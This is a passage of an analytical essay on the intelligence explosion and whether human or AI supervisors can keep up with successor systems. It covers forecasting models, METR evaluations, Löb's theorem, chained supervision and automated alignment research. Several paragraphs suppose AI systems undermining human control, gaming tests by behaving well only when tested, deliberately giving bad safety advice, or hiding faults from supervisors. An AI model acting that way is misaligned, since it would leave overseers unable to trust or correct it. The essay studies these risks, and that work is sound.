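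If they are right, people were safe in mid-2026 more because these models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe than because anyone could supervise them. That protection weakens as models improve. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

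Better measurements would help supervisors know when they can no longer rely on a model's limitations. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish their models' scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests. A supervisor with only those scores would not know whether she was controlling the system or it had so far had no reason to resist.

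## The intelligence explosion and the supervision of successor systems

If people were safe in 2026 mainly because AI systems were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, it matters how fast those systems improve. According to an argument from the 1960s, they could improve extremely fast once they can do the work of AI researchers.

### Good's argument and its condition

I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. The resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

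Good concluded that people would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*).

Good's condition depends on people's ability to check the machine's work, as well as on its docility. If the machine recommends a safeguard for its successor, the safeguard could be flawed, either because the machine made a mistake or because it deliberately gave bad advice, and people would need to be able to detect the flaw.

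In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's idea into an explicit argument. He uses "AI" for a machine at the human level, "AI+" for one above it and "AI++" for one far above it.

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades or years. Each premise assumes that nothing, such as a war or a decision to halt research, stops intelligent systems from using their ability to design others.

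Chalmers supports the first premise by pointing out that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so engineers should be able to produce it too. The second premise depends on whether their method can be improved to produce greater intelligence. Having children produces human-level minds, but parents can't adjust the method to produce much cleverer ones. AI developers can add computing power or improve the training, and have done so for years.

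The third premise is the most disputed. It assumes that a more intelligent system is also better at designing intelligent systems, by a large enough margin to keep the process going. How far the process goes depends on whether the gains shrink, and how quickly. If every generation were 10 per cent more intelligent than the last on some scale, the fiftieth successor would be about 117 times as intelligent as the original. But if the first gain were 10 per cent and each later gain were half the one before, no successor would be more than about 21 per cent above the original.

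### One project or a whole economy

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the intelligence explosion with the economist Robin Hanson on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky thought that a single project might find a few key insights and build a system that improved itself far beyond everyone else's, perhaps within weeks. He argued that people had always used the same brains to invent better tools, so past rates of progress would be a poor guide once a system could do the research to improve itself.

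Hanson replied that large gains in ability usually come from many small innovations, which different organisations make and then copy or buy from each other. A team that automated its own research would still have to outpace the rest of the world combined. He accepted that machines could make the economy grow enormously faster, but he expected the growth to be spread across many firms.

Events have partly supported both Yudkowsky and Hanson. In 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki wrote in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that modern AI's techniques for specific abilities mostly harness one simple process, training a system to predict a very large body of text. That is closer to the few key insights Yudkowsky expected than to Hanson's many small ones. But this training takes enormous data centres, and several companies are improving their systems at once, as Hanson expected.

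If Hanson is right, supervisors would at least have rival systems to compare, but not necessarily more time, because a whole industry can improve too fast for them to follow.

### Whether good ideas run out

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that rapid growth would last. According to a summary of his paper *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, he argues that sustained exponential growth is an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, and that good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Spending on drug and agricultural research, for example, has brought rapidly diminishing returns. If research became 5 per cent less productive with each cycle of self-improvement, the same effort would achieve only about 8 per cent as much after fifty cycles.

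The history of computer chips illustrates both the objection and a reply to it. Engineers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years for decades, but by one well-known estimate they eventually needed 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s to keep this up, because ideas had become harder to find. Better chips did not create more engineers, but if AI systems did the research, every improvement would also add to the research workforce. Progress would then slow only if the problems became harder faster than the workforce grew.

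*Rebooting the Singularity*, a reply to recent philosophical critics, defends the more modest hypothesis that there will be a period of rapid technological progress once AI systems can contribute to AI research. The period doesn't have to last forever, and even a year of very rapid progress could outpace supervision.

### When progress speeds itself up

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made the comparison between workforce and difficulty precise in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025). They assume that AI systems can do all AI research and that the amount of hardware stays the same, so progress comes only from better software.

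Suppose an AI system that does research writes one paper a month. After two papers, its software is twice as efficient, so the same hardware can run two copies. If the next doubling in efficiency takes six papers, two copies need three months to write them. If the doubling after that takes 18 papers, four copies need four and a half months. Each doubling takes longer than the last, and progress gradually dies out.

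Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers. Two researchers finish them in a month and a half. Ideas are still getting harder to find, but the workforce is growing faster than the difficulty. If this pattern continued, the doublings would take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.125 months, and so on, and infinitely many of them would take eight months in total. Physical limits would break the pattern before then.

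Eth and Davidson summarise the returns to research in a number, *r*, which is how many times the software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Each doubling of the software therefore requires 2<sup>1/*r*</sup> times as much effort as the one before. But the workforce has also doubled in the meantime, so the time needed changes by a factor of

2<sup>1/*r*</sup> / 2 = 2<sup>1/*r* − 1</sup>

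If *r* is 1, this factor is 1 and every doubling takes the same time. If *r* is above 1, the factor is below 1 and progress accelerates. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes 30 days.

| *r* | Change with each doubling | Length of the first five doublings, in days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 30, 41, 55, 74, 100 |
| 1 | No change | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 |
| 3 | 37% shorter | 30, 19, 12, 7.6, 4.8 |

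Even with *r* at 0.7, software would become about 30 times better in under a year, so progress that eventually slows to a stop could still be very hard to supervise while it lasts.

Eth and Davidson draw on estimates of *r* from past research by people. The central estimates are 1.4 for image recognition, 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method for finding the best allocation of resources) and 1.6 for the amount of data a system needs to learn by trial and error. The range for image recognition is 0.8 to 2.4. After allowing for improvements these studies miss, Eth and Davidson put *r* for AI software at roughly 1 to 4. They lower this to between 0.5 and 2 to account for fixed hardware, because past researchers often found new ideas by using larger computers than anyone had before.

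The estimates are therefore compatible with both outcomes. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that experts disagree so much because the data and models behind such estimates are flawed. The estimate for image recognition, for example, measures research effort by counting the people who published papers, without adjusting for their ability or how much computing they used.

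Limited computing power may also hold research back. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that an explosion is possible only if additional research labour can substitute for additional computing. A million AI researchers would not get far if testing each promising idea took a month on the same data centre. They might design smaller experiments, or predict results well enough to skip many experiments, but nobody knows how much this would help.

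Training takes time as well, often months for the most capable systems. Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use some of the gains in efficiency to train faster. If training became 30 times more efficient, they could finish in a third of the time and still put the equivalent of ten times as much computing into the new system. Training time would therefore delay an explosion but probably not prevent one.

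### How fast AI was improving in late 2026

METR measures AI progress by "time horizon", the length of task that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. Public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If the trend continued for another year, they would reach about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

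These numbers need careful interpretation. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and found that those taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The tasks also differ from ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

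Progress has been fastest where a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, but notes that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. When METR had models score philosophical arguments, the models did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

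OpenAI has published another kind of evidence, its record of pretraining loss. This loss measures how badly a model, before the later stages of its training, predicts text it has not seen. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's results on a fixed sample of the company's own code, leaving out an internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

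overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the figures. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began to produce major results in mathematics. Pachocki also wrote that fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably arrive in an avalanche as soon as 2027.

The record shows a change in early 2026 but not its cause. More computing power, better data and human ideas can all reduce loss. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined confidential data at one company to find out how much AI itself contributes. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3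 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. But Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion.

Researchers draw different conclusions about an intelligence explosion. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect that in 2027 a company will probably have AI systems that do research better than any human team, unless it deliberately slows down. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, says that AI is adding more research labour than he had thought, which makes accelerating progress more likely. But a doubling of speed does not show whether a shortage of computing power would prevent, say, a tenfold speedup, and he thinks the outcome "could still go either way".

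The researcher Ege Erdil expects slower progress. In Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he gave about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040. AI's results on the tests that METR can mark automatically make the shorter forecasts look reasonable, but its weaker results on judgement and everyday work give some support to Erdil's view. Choosing what to investigate is a large part of research, and nobody has yet shown that AI can do it as well as the best people.

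### Less time to study each system

METR's investigation of Anthropic took a few months. At the pace of AI progress in 2026, what it described was only somewhat out of date when the report appeared. During an intelligence explosion, a system described in a similar report would already be far less capable than its successors by the time of publication.

If evaluators needed 75 days to study a new system, software in the table's example would double twice in that time with *r* at 0.7, and a system four times as good would already be in use when they finished. With *r* at 3, software would double five times, and the system in use would be 32 times as good. The doublings measure how much research the systems can do, not whether they think in a new way, but the amount of research alone could be enough for supervisors to fall behind.

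The usual ways of catching up also take time. Grandmasters needed training to learn a few of AlphaZero's ideas, and mathematicians were still working through the Riemann proof weeks after computers had checked it. If people are always studying a system that developers have already replaced, they may never learn enough about any one system to notice when their tests stop working.

Companies could slow down. Pachocki proposed that developers set common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour to an agreed standard. Jared Kaplan (2026), of Anthropic, supports the aim in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writing that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", but he sees drawbacks in using loss to set the limits. Loss does not reflect the later stage of training that teaches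 a model to solve scientific problems and write code, so a company could stay below the limit while its system became a much better researcher. Such a plan also needs a way to tell when people understand a system well enough, which is harder to measure than loss.

### Approving a successor without knowing its moves

If people can't keep up with every new system, each system might examine the next one for them. It would then have to approve a more capable successor for general reasons, without foreseeing exactly what the successor would do. This problem is called Vingean reflection.

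Yudkowsky and the mathematician Marcello Herreshoff studied a simple case in 2013. Imagine a system, A, that acts only when it has proved that the action is safe. It designs a successor, B, that follows the same rule and uses the same proof system, meaning the same axioms and rules of inference, but finds proofs much faster. A can't list everything B will do, but it would like to argue as follows:

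1. B will act only if it has proved that the action is safe.
2. Whatever B proves is true.

Therefore, everything B does will be safe.

The second premise is the difficult one. Because A and B use the same proof system, A would have to prove that its own system proves only true statements. Löb's theorem, published by the logician Martin Löb in 1955, shows that A can't do this without making its proofs worthless. The theorem applies to formal systems strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. If such a system proves "if this statement has a proof here, then it is true", it also proves the statement itself. A system that proved this conditional for every statement would therefore prove every statement, including false ones.

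So if A's system could prove that sentence for every statement, it would prove every statement, including "0 = 1" and any claim that the intelligence explosion is safe. A consistent system can prove that sentence only for statements it already proves.

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which says that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose a system proves that if *P* has a proof, then *P* is true. Adding "*P* is false" as an axiom gives an enlarged system that can deduce that *P* has no proof in the original one. This is equivalent to saying that the new axiom causes no contradiction, so the enlarged system has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, it must be inconsistent. Since assuming that *P* is false leads to a contradiction, the original system proves *P*.

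A can still check a proof that B has already found, going through it line by line as Lean's kernel does. A could therefore insist on seeing each proof before B acts. This might work well when proofs are short and decisions are few, but A would have to supervise B permanently and couldn't simply approve its design.

Researchers have found partial ways around the theorem. One is to give B a weaker proof system than A's, because a stronger system can sometimes prove that a weaker one makes no mistakes. B must then give its own successor an even weaker system. If A starts with fifty such levels below it, the line has to stop after fifty successors. Each successor can also prove less than its maker, whereas a designer would want it to prove more.

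Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also looked for ways to avoid this loss of strength. Some of these run into the "procrastination paradox". Suppose a system has to press a button eventually, but can do so on any day. If it can trust its successor completely, it can prove that the successor will ensure the button gets pressed, and so leave the job to it. Each successor reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses the button.

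Another approach uses probabilities instead of proofs. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues showed that a system can consistently assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities, provided it allows for an arbitrarily small error. In 2016 the mathematician Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described logical induction, a method by which a system gradually learns to trust its own later judgements about mathematics. But the method needs far more computing power than anyone could supply, and its guarantees apply in the long run, so they don't cover the decision to switch on a particular successor.

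Löb's theorem limits every mind that reasons by proof, so it gives no reason to think people are worse placed than machines. It also doesn't rule out reasonable trust without proof. Mathematicians rely on ordinary arithmetic although they can't prove it consistent using arithmetic alone. An AI could similarly trust its successor because the successor had passed many tests. The AI would then be relying on the same kind of evidence as human supervisors, and a successor that behaved differently during tests could mislead it in the same way.

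Present AI systems are even further from the example, because they don't prove that their actions are safe and their developers don't design them part by part. Developers choose the data and the training method, and training then sets the values of billions of parameters. An AI system that trained its successor this way would know the data and the method, but it might be as unsure as people are about which goals the successor had acquired. It could, however, run many more tests and read much more of the successor's reasoning than people could, and it might find the successor's concepts more familiar.

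An AI system with its own aims would also have a reason to be careful about building a successor, which might not share those aims. Until it solved this problem, it might prefer not to build one, which would slow an intelligence explosion. If it did solve the problem, the successor would share its aims, which would help people only if those were the aims they had wanted the system to have.

### A chain of fifty supervisors

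In an explosion, a chain of supervisors like those that Engels and colleagues studied might need a great many links. If each link holds with probability 0.99, independently of the others, then fifty links all hold with probability

0.99<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.61

So even very reliable links leave a 39 per cent chance that at least one fails.

The links may not be independent. Suppose all fifty supervisors use the same method, and there is a 1 per cent chance that it has a flaw that defeats them all. Each link still holds with probability 0.99, but the links all fail together, so the whole chain also holds with probability 0.99. At the other extreme, suppose each supervisor has a different weakness and no two ever fail in the same chain. The fifty risks of 1 per cent then add up to 50 per cent, so the chain holds only half the time.

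Shared methods are probably more realistic, since developers tend to reuse what works and models often make the same mistakes. But the higher figure is less reassuring than it looks, because with a shared flaw there would be no isolated failure early in the chain to warn people, and no later supervisor would catch what the first one missed.

Later links would also probably be less reliable than the first, because later systems would be more capable of hiding their faults and people would have less experience with them. If the risk of failure were 1 per cent at the first link and rose by a tenth of a percentage point at each later one, it would still be below 6 per cent at the fiftieth, but the chance of all fifty links holding would be only about 17 per cent.

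Small errors can also build up without any link in the chain clearly failing. If a carpenter cuts fifty shelves, using each as the pattern for the next, every shelf may match its pattern to within a millimetre although the last is several centimetres too long. She can avoid this by measuring every shelf against the first. Supervisors could likewise compare each new system with the standards people set at the start, instead of with its predecessor. But people would need to tell whether a very capable system still met those standards, and they built the chain because they couldn't judge such a system directly.

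People can improve the odds if they notice failures in time to repair them. If they caught and fixed nine failures out of ten, the risk at each link would fall from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, and fifty links would hold about 95 per cent of the time. But repairs require a pause, and in the example with *r* at 3, the tenth doubling would take only about eleven hours. If developers added a link with every doubling, people could hardly read a report on one system before the next was ready, and they would have to let the machines they were supervising decide whether to pause.

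### AI systems as alignment researchers

AI systems might also help by improving supervision methods as fast as they improve everything else. This would be a modern version of Good's condition that the machine tell us how to control it.

Some evidence suggests that AI systems can do alignment research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, describes AI agents that worked as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

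This is an advance, because developers want to remove these failures and an AI agent can try many more remedies than a person can. But the agents worked on problems that already had a measure. To reduce sycophancy, for example, an agent can repeatedly change the training and count how often the model agrees with a user's false statement. The agent doesn't have to decide what sycophancy is or whether the count measures it.

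A measure can also improve while the problem remains. A model might learn to contradict obvious errors but still flatter users about their business plans, where nobody has labelled the right answer. A model that behaved well only when it recognised a test would get an excellent score. Researchers can examine the result closely when they work with small models, which are unlikely to hide their faults deliberately, but they could not assume either with a superior mind.

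The harder task is to recognise a failure that nobody has yet described and work out how to detect it. *TASTE* found that models were poor at predicting which safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer, although the researchers often disagreed among themselves. In a test closer to the task itself, Newsroom America reports, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. AI agents could therefore greatly speed up the fixing of known failures while people still had to find the unknown ones at their own pace.
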